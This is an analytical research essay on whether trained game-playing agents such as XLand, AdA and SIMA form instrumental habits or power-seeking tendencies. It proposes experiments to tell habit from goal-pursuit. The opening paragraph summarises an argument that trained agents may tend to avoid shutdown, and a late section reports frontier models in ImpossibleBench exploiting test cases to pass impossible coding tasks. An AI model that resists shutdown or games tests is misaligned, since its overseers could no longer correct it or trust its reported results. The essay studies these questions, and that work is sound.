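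*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses the gap between optimal agents and trained ones. It considers an agent that could be shut down in a new situation after training. The argument is that swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training. But the swap makes avoiding shutdown more attractive if the discount factor is high enough, because the agent can collect a repeated reward many times and a shutdown reward only once. At XLand's discount factor of 0.99, a reward collected at every step forever is worth 100 times the same reward collected once, so the discount factor is probably high enough.

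But XLand has no shutdown, and the closest thing to it is a pit with no way out.

### The chasm and the climb

An agent that valued its options would stay out of that pit, because falling in makes most of what it might have wanted to do impossible. The reversibility limit doesn't apply here, since the agent can't get back. XLand's agents fell in, which is the clearest evidence in the paper against the idea that they work out for themselves which behaviours are useful for many goals.

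The fall is much weaker evidence against a learned habit, because training had given the agents no reason to be careful near edges. The agent may also have had little to lose under its current goal, if it expected not to reach the object anyway.

The climb is the best evidence for the opposite view. Slabs had presumably rarely served as ramps in training, so the jump in the agent's value estimate suggests that its network could recognise a new kind of route.

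Throwing objects could help the agent without any planning, if it creates new arrangements and the agent recognises the useful ones. The habit would then be useful when the agent has no better idea, which fits the cube puzzle. This would also explain the chasm, because trying things and keeping what works is a bad method when the first mistake is permanent.

The weak point in this account is that it lacks a comparison. The films show agents succeeding when they throw objects, but the team doesn't report how often an agent in the same room would have succeeded without throwing anything.

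### How far ahead does the agent look?

Persistence can look like planning. In the cube puzzle the agent kept going for about 50 seconds before it earned anything, and a person who did that would probably have had the end in mind. The discount factor makes this a poor explanation for the agent. An episode runs at 7.5 steps per second, so a reward 50 seconds away is 375 steps away and counts for

$$0.99^{375} \approx 0.023$$

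or about 2% of an immediate reward.

| Time until the reward | Steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 75 | 47% |
| 20 seconds | 150 | 22% |
| 30 seconds | 225 | 10% |
| 50 seconds | 375 | 2.3% |
| 2 minutes | 900 | 0.01% |

If the agent had known at the start that it would solve the puzzle after 50 seconds and earn reward from then on, the discounted value of that reward would have been about 2.3, compared with about 99 for an agent that earned reward from the first step. Training would have done little to strengthen a plan with such a small value.

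Persisting still makes sense because trying carries no penalty, but the agent can keep going for 50 seconds without looking that far ahead. Suppose each rearrangement takes five seconds and has a one-in-ten chance of meeting the goal. That chance is worth about 7 points, three times as much as certain success in 50 seconds. After each failure the agent faces much the same prospect again, so it would keep trying, and its series of short attempts would look like a long plan to an observer.

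The agent's low value estimate in the cube puzzle fits this explanation better than it fits a long plan, but not perfectly, since the estimate stayed low even after the agent succeeded.

### A test of usefulness

An experimenter could fairly easily test whether the throwing helps. The agent's action at each step has six separate parts, one of which is a yes-or-no choice about grabbing. The experimenter could fix that part at "no" for a whole episode and leave the others alone.

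Switching off grabbing would ruin the agent's score on goals that require it to move an object. The informative cases are goals it could meet by walking, such as being near a pyramid, in worlds where the route is hard to find or missing. If participation on those tasks stayed the same without grabbing, the throwing would be doing no good, and the case for an instrumental habit would be limited to the ordinary handling of objects that most XLand goals require. If participation fell, the throwing would be useful. It would also help to run the test in worlds with inescapable pits, where a habit that helps in ordinary worlds might do more harm than good.

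## Do the behaviours persist when they serve no purpose?

If an agent throws objects around in rooms where throwing doesn't help, usefulness can't explain why it throws them there. It could instead have a standing disposition to move whatever objects are at hand when its goal is unmet and it sees no way to meet it. The disposition is stable if the agent keeps responding this way in different worlds and under different goals, including where the response is useless.

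### Habits and wants

A man who bites his nails when he is nervous has a standing disposition to bite them, but he doesn't want bitten nails and wouldn't go out of his way to make himself nervous. A stamp collector will cross town for stamps because she wants them for their own sake.

With a trained agent, we can ask whether it gives up reward in order to do the thing. Let $V_{\text{without}}$ be the reward it could expect from some moment onwards if it left the behaviour out, and $V_{\text{with}}$ the reward it expects if it doesn't. The price of the behaviour is

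$$c = V_{\text{without}} - V_{\text{with}}.$$

If $c$ is zero or negative, the behaviour doesn't reduce the agent's reward and may increase it, so we learn little from seeing it continue. If $c$ is positive and the agent does it anyway, the reward on offer doesn't explain the behaviour.

An agent that keeps doing something even when it does worse as a result doesn't necessarily want to do it, though. It may just be a habit, as when a Londoner in Paris looks right before crossing the road, although the nearest cars come from the left. Other situations are better for telling wants from habits.

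| Situation | Standing disposition | Wanting it for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is absent | The agent doesn't do it | The agent looks for a chance to do it |
| The usual way of doing it no longer works | The agent repeats the usual attempt, or stops | The agent finds another way |
| Doing it requires a long detour | The agent doesn't make the detour | The agent makes it, up to some price |

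### What happens after success

In XLand, an agent loses no reward by moving objects while its goal is unmet and it knows no better way to reach it, but it can lose reward by moving them once the goal is met. An agent with 500 steps left that pulled apart a rewarding layout and took ten seconds to rebuild it would lose 75 of a possible 500 points.

The best time in an ordinary episode to check whether an agent moves objects for the sake of it is therefore after it succeeds, and the final XLand agent doesn't seem to. It stopped shuffling the three cubes once their layout met the goal. In King of the Hill, where a player gets reward for being alone on the top floor, Stooke and colleagues report that the agent stayed at the top once it got there. These are descriptions of a few games, without counts, but they all suggest that the behaviours are a fallback that the agent drops once it succeeds.

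The closest thing to an exception is the fourth-generation agent's behaviour in a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, where a player gets reward for holding a sphere unless the other player holds the colour that beats it. In one probe task, the co-player always went for the yellow sphere, which beats black. The fourth-generation agent tended to pick a sphere at random, and when it picked the black one it got no reward. The fifth-generation agent took the yellow sphere from the co-player and kept it. The fourth-generation agent may not have learned how the game works, so this isn't good evidence that it tended to hold spheres regardless of reward.

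### Does the network register success?

The agent never observes its reward, so success can stop a behaviour only if the agent's network represents success internally. The evidence that it does comes from the same analysis that showed where the network represents whether the agent is holding something. That analysis used a Kohonen network, or self-organising map, which arranges complex data in two dimensions so that similar items are close together.

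The team used activations from three parts of the network: the memory, the part that encodes the goal, and the goal attention module. (The figure of 3,000 episodes comes from the appendix, while the main text mentions 30,000.) For each part, they fitted a separate map of 900 points arranged in a disc. Each step of the fitting takes a recorded moment, finds the closest point on the map, and moves that point a little towards it. Neighbouring points move too, but by less. Eventually each point stands for one kind of internal state, with similar kinds next to it. The fitting uses no labels, so no information about success goes into the map.

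The labels come in afterwards. For a property $p$, such as "the goal is currently met", the team calculated the share of moments at each point $i$ that had the property:

$$c_{pi} = \frac{\text{moments at point } i \text{ with property } p}{\text{all moments at point } i}$$

They then guessed that a moment had the property if its point's share was at least some cut-off $T$, and scored the guesses by balanced accuracy:

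$$\text{BAC} = \max_T \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right]$$

The first fraction is the share of correct guesses among moments with the property, and the second is the share among moments without it. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If the agent met its goal at only 10% of moments, always guessing "not met" would give 90% ordinary accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

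Correctly classifying 85% of the successful moments and 75% of the others would just meet the team's threshold of 0.8. This threshold is a convention, and the text mostly reports which properties passed it, not by how much.

Being in a rewarding state passed the test, as did a stricter version that counted a moment only if the network's predictions about the relevant predicates were also correct. The team also found single points on the map that reached a balanced accuracy of more than 75% on their own for success and three other properties.

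This is good evidence, across many episodes and goals, that the network's activity differs between successful and unsuccessful moments. It is weaker evidence that the agent stops because it recognises success. Successful moments also come later in the episode, often with the agent standing still and the relevant objects in view, and a map could separate them partly by those differences.

The map of the goal encoder clearly separated moments when the agent was one predicate away from reward from moments when it was further away, even though the goal encoder has no information about the state of the world. This is probably because a goal with a single predicate can never be more than one predicate away from being met, so the goal alone allows a good guess at the distance.

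The cube puzzle is awkward too, because the network showed neither the "content" pattern nor a high value estimate when the agent stopped moving the cubes. This is the clearest filmed case of the agent stopping at the right time, yet there was little sign that the network had registered success.

An intervention would be more informative. A researcher could overwrite the network's activations during an unsolved puzzle with activations from a successful moment, then see whether the agent stopped moving objects. Stooke and colleagues report no such experiment.

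### Avoiding conflict without a visible gain

The XLand paper's best counts of behaviour come from a game in which one player can use either the purple or the yellow sphere and the other wants the yellow one. Agents in the first role increasingly chose the purple sphere, which kept them out of the other player's way, although this didn't seem to raise their scores.

The 13 copies of the agent were saved 10 billion training steps apart. According to the appendix, all 1,000 episodes for each of the 169 pairings took place in a single world, although the main text describes 1,000 different worlds. The players started equally far from both spheres and could see all the target floors, so neither distance nor the need to search gave them a reason to prefer one sphere.

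Conflict avoidance grew when copies played against themselves. Early copies playing against later ones didn't avoid conflict, and their scores fell as their opponents improved.

The agents gave up no reward by taking the purple sphere in this game, so their choice doesn't show that training gave them a disposition to avoid conflict regardless of reward. To test whether they would give up reward to avoid conflict, the team would have had to put the purple sphere further away and see how far the agents would go for it.

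The flat score also doesn't show that avoidance was useless, because the opponents got better too. For example, early copies might score 0.8 when they both go for the yellow sphere, since neither is good at taking it from the other. Later copies might score only 0.5 if they fought over it and 0.8 if they didn't. The score would then stay flat, even though avoidance raised it by 0.3 by the end. The falling scores of early copies against stronger opponents are consistent with this explanation, though those copies were also less skilled in general.

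It is also unclear whether the behaviour is conflict avoidance. The agent can't see the other player's goal, so it would have to infer from movements alone that the other player was after the yellow sphere. A growing preference for purple, or for the side of the room where the purple sphere was, would produce the same counts. Swapping the colours or using a co-player that never moves would distinguish these explanations, but the team mentions neither test.

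A second game has a similar limitation. The team built a version of Chicken, a standard problem in game theory where each player can cooperate or try to dominate:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 1 each | 1 for me, 2 for the other |
| **I dominate** | 2 for me, 1 for the other | 0 each |

As training went on, the agent cooperated more when playing against copies of itself and dominated more when playing against copies from very early in training. The team suggests that cooperation only works if both sides are capable of it.

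But XLand can't give a reward of 2, so the team represented the higher payoff by offering players two options for dominating and one for cooperating. Meeting two options at once earns no more than meeting one. The agents may have become more cooperative, but cooperating with a cooperative partner didn't reduce their reward at any step, although it left them fewer ways to earn it.

### Agents that kept collecting keys

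Researchers have separated habit from reward more clearly in simpler games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, but picking up a key earned nothing by itself. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The team then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

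The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half of them were useful. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures, leaving chests unopened.

Collecting surplus keys usually reduced the agent's reward only slightly. The agent trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a later chest by about 5%. When it went after the pictures, it missed out on whole chests. In both cases, the agent gave up reward for keys.

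It is less clear that the agent was pursuing keys for their own sake. The detours suggest it was, and Langosco and colleagues say it learned the objective of collecting as many keys as possible. The pictures suggest a cruder response to anything that looks like a key. The team calls the general problem goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue.

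*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) has a similar example with apples, monsters and shields. A shield protects the agent from one monster, and both the shield and the monster disappear when they collide. In 200-step episodes, agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations with no monsters left during training, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

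The agents overvalued keys and shields because they never had a surplus of them in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this by comparing the true goal, which rewards only chests, with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent would behave almost the same under either goal, because both lead it to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that valued keys would behave differently, taking long detours to collect them and reaching the chests later.

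In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent had to reach a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behaviour.

In the last three generations of XLand's training, whenever the agent met its goal early in an episode, moving the wrong object during the long remaining stretch reduced its reward. An agent that moved objects for no purpose would have scored badly in millions of such episodes. That may be why the final agent stops moving objects once it has met its goal, while the key-collecting agent didn't stop collecting keys.

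But in the training tasks, handling objects while the goal was unmet seldom reduced the agents' reward. In that respect, XLand's agents were like an agent trained only where it needed every key it found.

### Pacing that turned out to have a purpose

Sometimes a behaviour looks useless because the observer doesn't know what it is for. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so circling lowered its reward without making progress.

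Their explanation is that the agent was buying time to think. Its network runs a fixed amount of computation per step and carries the results over to the next, so walking in a circle gives it more computation before it has to commit itself. Several results support this:

- Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level, before any irreversible push.
- The researchers could read the agent's planned box movements from its activations. These plans were worse than usual when a circle started, and improved about 60% faster during circles than at other times.
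- When they froze the game for six steps at the start, so that the network could compute without moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.
- When they retrained the agent with a cheaper "do nothing" action, it stood still more and walked in circles less.

An agent loses 0.6 points by pacing for six steps and earns 10 for finishing a level. Counting only that bonus, the pacing makes up for the lost points if it raises the chance of finishing by 6 percentage points. Six free thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7% overall, and extra thinking helped more on levels with long solutions, which suggests that pacing is probably worthwhile on hard levels but not on easy ones.

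The same agent also walks in circles once a level has become unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded these circles from their analysis. A viewer who saw only one circle couldn't tell whether the agent was preparing or moving aimlessly.

It seems unlikely that the XLand agent also throws objects to gain time. It can pause by standing still, without penalty, and throwing objects changes the scene it would be thinking about. Its network also differs from the Sokoban agent's, whose recurrent layers receive the whole puzzle, including the targets, and can improve a plan from step to step. The XLand agent's memory never receives the goal, and the module that does has no memory, so extra steps can't refine a plan for a particular goal in the same way. They could still help the agent form a better picture of the room.

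Copying the Sokoban experiment would be an easy way to check this. The test would freeze the world for a few seconds when the agent gets stuck, then measure whether it throws fewer objects afterwards.

### Early agency or a bundle of habits?

People who work on AI risk disagreed about what the XLand results meant. Some saw an early, weak form of general agency. They compared the agents to GPT-1, the first and fairly limited model in OpenAI's GPT series, and expected more computing power to produce something much more capable. They would expect a system that pursues whatever goal it has to experiment and check as these agents do.

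Others see trained agents as collections of habits, each triggered by a certain kind of situation and strengthened because it tended to come before reward. Such an agent can seem to anticipate events when it has only met many similar situations before.

| What the XLand agent did | If it is an early general agent | If it is a bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped shuffling when an unfamiliar puzzle was solved | Expected | Possible, if the habit is tied to the goal being unmet and not to particular objects |
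| Froze a slab in a usable position | Expected | Possible, if it freezes many things and only this one was filmed |
| Walked into a chasm it could not leave | Surprising, unless it expected to be able to get out | Expected |
| Never tested how a co-player would respond to it | Surprising | Expected |

The team also checked whether the agent's value estimates were coherent. A goal with several options should be worth at least as much as its best option, since the agent can always choose that one. The estimates met this condition about 90% of the time. Training included a loss that pushed them in this direction, so the result may be weaker evidence of general agency than it appears.

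The training method doesn't settle the question either. DeepMind used a model-free method, meaning that the agent has no explicit model of how the world works. An agent trained this way can still plan rather than act only from habit, and researchers can look inside it to find out whether it does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that the Sokoban agent, which is also model-free, forms plans internally, drops routes that won't work and can be steered by changing the plans in its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the plans affect what it does, but they found no good evidence that it compares several plans and picks the best.

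Langosco and colleagues offer a way to make the disagreement precise. They ask which of two descriptions makes an agent's movements more probable. In one, the agent is pursuing some goal, and the probability is an average over possible reward functions $R$. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule $d$ from observations to actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

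Here $\tau$ is the sequence of movements, and $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. In a test on simulated movements in a small grid, the estimated probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for a policy that kept going to the place where its goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere.

The team acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and XLand is far larger than a grid. The idea still helps show what the two camps disagree about. A rule such as "move things while the goal is unmet, and stop when it is met" is a habit, but its trigger depends on recognising whether an arbitrary goal has been met. The more general the triggers are, the harder it is to tell a set of habits from an agent pursuing its goal, at least in worlds like those the agent trained in.

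## Do later agents behave the same way?

DeepMind trained all the XLand agents with one recipe, so the 2021 results alone can't show which parts of it produced the throwing, shuffling and checking. Agents that later teams trained in other ways give a partial answer. If an agent trained without self reward-play also uses trial and error with objects, then self reward-play isn't needed for that behavior. These comparisons are rough, because the later teams changed many things at once and weren't trying to explain XLand.

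### A world with hidden rules

DeepMind built a successor in 2023. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, describe an agent called AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, and the environment it trained in, XLand 2.0. The new environment keeps the generated worlds, the movable objects and the first-person view, and adds production rules. A production rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition comes true, the objects named in it vanish and the new ones appear:

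$$\text{near(yellow sphere, black cube)} \;\rightarrow\; \text{purple cube, black cube}$$

Under this rule, when a player carries a yellow sphere to within a metre of a black cube, a purple cube and a new black cube replace the two objects.

A task can hide some or all of this information. It may hide a whole rule, so that the player learns only that the rule exists, or just the rule's objects or the relation between them. Goals are simpler than in the first XLand. Each has a single predicate, possibly negated, that doesn't involve floors.

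In the probe task Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates one when the right two objects meet. Another destroys the ingredients, and then the player can't win.

AdA gets several attempts at each task. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets to its starting state. AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials, and the team tested it on up to 13. Its memory carries over between trials and clears only when the episode ends. The network's weights don't change during a test, so any improvement between trials must come from what the agent remembers. The memory is a Transformer-XL, which uses stored records of about the last 1,800 steps, or four minutes. When the team replaced it with a plain recurrent network, keeping the agent's total size the same, the agent could no longer adapt.

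At every step, AdA also receives its reward from the previous step, the time left and the number of trials to come. The XLand agents had to judge success by looking, which may be why the filmed agent kept looking over its cubes. If so, AdA should do less of this. Bauer and colleagues don't report where AdA looks after it moves something, so this is untested.

### How AdA's training differed

AdA trained on ordinary reward throughout, with no self reward-play and no population-based training. It did begin by imitating a teacher for 4 billion steps, as the later XLand generations had, but it copied the teacher at every step, whether or not the previous one had earned reward. The teacher was a smaller network that had itself learned from scratch on ordinary reward. The main agents therefore inherited nothing from the 2021 agents. (One side experiment, in a single empty room, did use a teacher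 descended from them.)

AdA's teacher learned without self reward-play or the zero discount, both of which had helped the 2021 agents, but it also used a different learning algorithm and had a better memory.

The choice of training tasks stayed selective. For the main agents the team used prioritised level replay, which keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks that currently seem most instructive and trains the agent only on those. A task's place depends on how badly the agent predicts its own future reward, averaged over the steps of the last trial:

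$$f_t = |r_t + \gamma\,\hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t|$$

Here $\hat v_t$ is the agent's value estimate at step $t$. The team uses only the last trial because large errors in early trials may just mean the agent is still exploring.

An impossible task can get a score above zero if the agent overestimates its value. Suppose AdA steadily estimates a value of 5 where no reward is available. Its error at each step is $|0 + 0.99 \times 5 - 5| = 0.05$. If the goal of a solvable task is suddenly met and the estimate jumps from 5 to 50, the error at that step is 45.5, which adds about 0.3 to the average over a 150-step trial. The solvable task would therefore usually replace the impossible one, and the impossible task's score would fall to zero once the agent's estimate reached zero.

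Impossible tasks should also have been rare in the pool. The team started each single-player task with its goal, added a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence, and then placed the objects needed to start the chain in the world. They also added up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules. Bauer and colleagues say the dead ends discourage the agent from triggering every rule it can find.

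AdA trained without several of the features that might have produced the XLand agents' habits, and it still experiments with objects. Training on ordinary reward can therefore produce trial and error with objects, which weakens the case for self reward-play as a necessary cause. But XLand 2.0 rewards experimenting much more directly than XLand did, because when the rules are hidden, trying things is often the only way to find out how to win. So AdA doesn't show that ordinary reward would have produced the same habits in the original XLand.

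### Does AdA experiment with its goal in view?

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had not trained on. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as a copy of itself that had trained on those tasks.

| Measure (single-player test tasks) | First trial | Thirteenth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks in its first trial, and more trials raised its score on over 80% of them. The team compared it with 100 human players on 30 hand-made probe tasks. AdA improved over about the same number of trials as the people did, though some players complained of lag.

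In one filmed episode of Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA scored 0 in its first trial, 13 in the second and 16 in the third. Bauer and colleagues say they consistently saw "structured hypothesis-driven exploration" across many probe tasks. By their description, the agent tries different combinations until it finds the solution or a dead end, and on later trials it gathers the right objects more efficiently. This claim is broader than any the 2021 team made about shuffling cubes, but it also rests on watching episodes. Bauer's team published no count of which combinations AdA tried or how often it repeated one that had failed.

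Rising scores alone aren't enough to tell whether an agent tests hypotheses or acts at random until something works and then repeats it. Another probe task, 3 Spheres Jumbled, would distinguish the two. Holding the right one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial, so its best first choice is a guess.

| Chance of choosing the right sphere | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
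|---|---|---|---|
| Never repeats a failed choice | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Repeats successes, otherwise guesses | 33% | 56% | 70% |

The team ran every probe task 50 times for each number of trials. That should be enough to tell 70% from 100%, but their discussion doesn't use the task this way.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a teacher that had practised on the probe tasks controlled the player during the first trial while AdA received the observations. AdA then took over. On tasks that needed one or two rules, AdA explored different objects to find the right rule if it had seen no demonstration, but triggered the right rule immediately if it had. On tasks with three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of the demonstrated rules and went on exploring. So AdA explores when it lacks information and mostly stops when it has it, as one would expect if it explored to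 reach the goal rather than for its own sake.

Another result suggests that AdA doesn't plan its experiments very far ahead. Its input includes the number of trials remaining, so with eight trials it might sensibly spend the first gathering information at the expense of reward. But its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this may be the best policy for these tasks, or that training may have discouraged AdA from giving up early reward for later reward, because it learned from the rewards in every trial and later ones were discounted. The discount is the same as in XLand, so with 20-second trials a reward one trial later counts for only about 22% of an immediate one.

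The simplest reading is that AdA's experimenting is a by-product of trying to win now, though equal scores don't prove equal behaviour. On many tasks, experimenting to learn and trying to win now would look the same, because the quickest way to learn whether a combination works is to try it.

### Lost trials, restraint and a habit that ignored the goal

XLand 2.0 also changes what an agent should do once a task has become unsolvable. After a dead end, no action can earn reward for the rest of the trial. But AdA, unlike the original XLand agent, can use the remaining time to test other combinations, which may help it in the next trial. In the last trial, such tests no longer help. If AdA experimented as much after a dead end in its last trial as in earlier ones, the behaviour would look like a habit, but if it stopped, its earlier experiments would look like information-gathering. The published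 trajectories show AdA reaching dead ends, but the team doesn't describe what AdA did afterwards.

Three of the probe tasks punish exactly the behaviours that the XLand agents seemed to fall back on:

- Don't Act begins with the goal already met. If the player lifts or touches either of the two objects in the world, the object vanishes and no more reward is possible.
- Don't Peek also begins with the goal met, but looking at an object destroys it. The best strategy is to stare at the sky.
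- Push, Don't Lift destroys any object that the player lifts, although the player can still push the cubes with its body. The vast majority of the training tasks required lifting.

An agent might reasonably fail the first trial of each task, because the rules are hidden. The second trial is more revealing because by then the agent has seen its reward disappear or its objects vanish. An agent strongly inclined to grab things regardless of its goal would grab them again. Bauer and colleagues don't describe AdA's behaviour in any of the three tasks.

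The AdA team reports one case of something close to goal-independent behaviour. Two probe tasks use the same world, with a black cube down a path to the left and a yellow cube down a path to the right. The tasks differ only in which cube the agent has to find, and neither cube is visible from the point where the paths divide. With few trials, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, and in the run the team illustrates, it went to the black one. They conclude it may have acquired a bias in training, towards either black cubes or objects on its left. They didn't separate these two explanations, which would require testing AdA in a mirror image of the world.

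This kind of comparison is missing for the 2021 agents. It revealed a habit that served no purpose under one of the two goals and that no feature of XLand's early training can have caused. The habit concerns navigation, though, so it is little evidence about throwing or shuffling. AdA also dropped it easily, going to the yellow cube in its next trial after a demonstration.

AdA doesn't try everything either. Another version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists Spacer Tool among a small set of tasks that people can solve and AdA can't. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the solution is to push them with a third object. The team points out that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's tasks. AdA's failure here resembles the XLand agent's failure to experiment with a co-player that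 followed it around. Both agents seem to try little beyond variations on what earned reward in training.

### Agents that learned by copying people

DeepMind's next game-playing agents learned mainly from human players. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMA, which follows instructions such as "go to your ship" in commercial video games and research environments, using a keyboard and mouse. It learned by behavioural cloning, predicting a human player's next action from the screen and the instruction, and never received reward for completing a task.

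To check that SIMA used its instructions, the team trained and tested a separate agent without language, keeping the training otherwise the same. On a set of tasks in the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky*, this control succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced human players. The control never had instructions, so its results don't show what SIMA would do if someone withheld them. It was also trained only once, and success rates don't record what an agent was doing when it failed.

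Google DeepMind (2024) briefly describes the control as behaving in an "appropriate but aimless manner". For example, it may gather resources, a frequent behaviour in the games. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), it gathered resources instead of walking where it was told. Neither source gives a rate for this behaviour.

This is roughly what one would expect. A network that learns to predict human actions without seeing the instructions can at best learn what players do by default, adjusted for what the scene suggests about their goal. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, from which an agent can guess the task without reading the instructions. Some of the 11% probably comes from such guesses.

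They use the same idea to steer SIMA. At each step they compute the agent's action scores with the instruction and without it, then push the result away from the version without:

$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image, language}) + \lambda\big[\pi(\text{image, language}) - \pi(\text{image},\cdot)\big]$$

In an invented case with only two actions, the instruction is to walk to the ship and $\lambda$ is 1. The agent's probability of an action depends on the difference between the scores.

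| | Score for walking | Score for gathering | Probability of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.5 | 2.0 | 18% |
| With the instruction | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |
| After the push | 1.9 | 0.0 | 87% |

In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without this correction, though still much better than the control without language. So the trained agent alone followed its instructions less closely than it could have. XLand's agents had no such correction, so if their network also tended towards an average behaviour that ignored the goal, nothing counteracted this at test time.

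Human players gather resources because resources help with many things they might want to do later, so for them gathering is an instrumental habit. The control agent gathers because the people it copied did. It has no later plans that the resources could serve, and it would presumably stop if the team removed gathering from the recordings. A behaviour can therefore look useful for many goals without ever having been useful to the agent that shows it. XLand's agents had no human players to copy, so their habits can't have this origin, although later generations could have copied habits from their teachers in a similar way.

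*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a later DeepMind agent that again learns partly from its own experience. DeepMind built it on Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that also takes in images, and fine-tuned it on gameplay, most of it human. The agent can write out its reasoning as well as press keys. To improve in an unfamiliar game, it practises on tasks that one Gemini model proposes, and another judges whether it succeeded. This practice could strengthen habits from human play or train them away, depending on what the judging model rewards. Idle gathering would probably survive if the judge looked only at whether the agent eventually finished the task.

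### Language models with an impossible task, or with none

More recent work has tested language-model agents on tasks that resemble XLand's unsolvable ones. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that a model can pass only by exploiting the test cases. Frontier models frequently did so, and stronger models generally cheated more.

ImpossibleBench's tasks are impossible in a different sense from XLand's, where no behaviour does better than any other. In ImpossibleBench, a model can succeed by a route the designers didn't intend, and a model that has learned to make tests pass has a reason to take it. An XLand agent can't satisfy the reward formula without meeting the goal, because the formula is the goal.

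The pass rate also measures cheating rather than persistence. A model that reports the contradiction at once and a model that tries honestly until it runs out of attempts both fail the tests, so the pass rate doesn't show whether a model stopped or kept trying, which is the question XLand raises.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google without a task. Across 18 runs in total, the models operated in a continuous loop, with lasting memory and feedback from their own earlier output. Some agents produced projects that ran over many cycles, some investigated their own thinking processes, and some developed theories about their own nature. What an agent did depended strongly on the model, and some models behaved the same way in all of their runs.

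With so few runs, this consistency is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each model had three runs, and each run was equally likely to show any of the three patterns, a given model would show the same pattern every time with probability 1/9. Two or more of the six models would do so about 14% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. More runs per model would easily settle the question.

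If the result holds up, it is a fairly good example of standing dispositions, since the models had the same set-up and no external goal that could explain the difference. It is weak evidence about XLand's agents, for two reasons. First, XLand's agents always had a goal, and an agent whose goal is unmet is in a different position from an agent without a task. Second, language models learned from an enormous amount of human text, including text in which people describe their projects and wonder about their own minds. A model that starts a project unprompted may be continuing a familiar kind of text, much as SIMA's control continued a familiar kind of play.

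Language models can often decline a task or say that it can't be done, because they can output text. An XLand agent has no such option, and if it stands still, an observer can't tell whether it has given up, believes it has succeeded, or hasn't started. We can therefore learn more from a language model's persistence on an impossible task than from an XLand agent's, since the model usually had an obvious alternative.

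AdA is the closest of these agents to the original ones, but even for AdA, the behaviour in the most informative situation has not been documented.

| Agent | How it learned | Situation | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final XLand agent (2021) | Its own play; self reward-play in two earlier generations; filtered tasks; reward hidden from the agent | Solvable puzzles | Shuffled cubes until the goal was met; threw objects about before building a ramp (one filmed episode each) |
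| Final XLand agent (2021) | As above | Unsolvable tasks | Not reported |
| AdA (2023) | Its own play on ordinary reward, which it can see; imitation of a teacher at every step; tasks chosen by prediction error | Hidden rules, repeated trials | Tried combinations of objects, then repeated what worked |
| AdA (2023) | As above | After a dead end | Not reported |
| SIMA's control without language (2024) | Copying human play; no reward | No instructions | Gathered resources and did other common things; no rates reported |
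| Models in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) | Human text, among other training | Coding tasks with no honest solution | Frequently exploited the tests |
| Szeider's agents (2025) | Human text, among other training | No task | Ran projects, studied their own thinking or theorised about their own nature |
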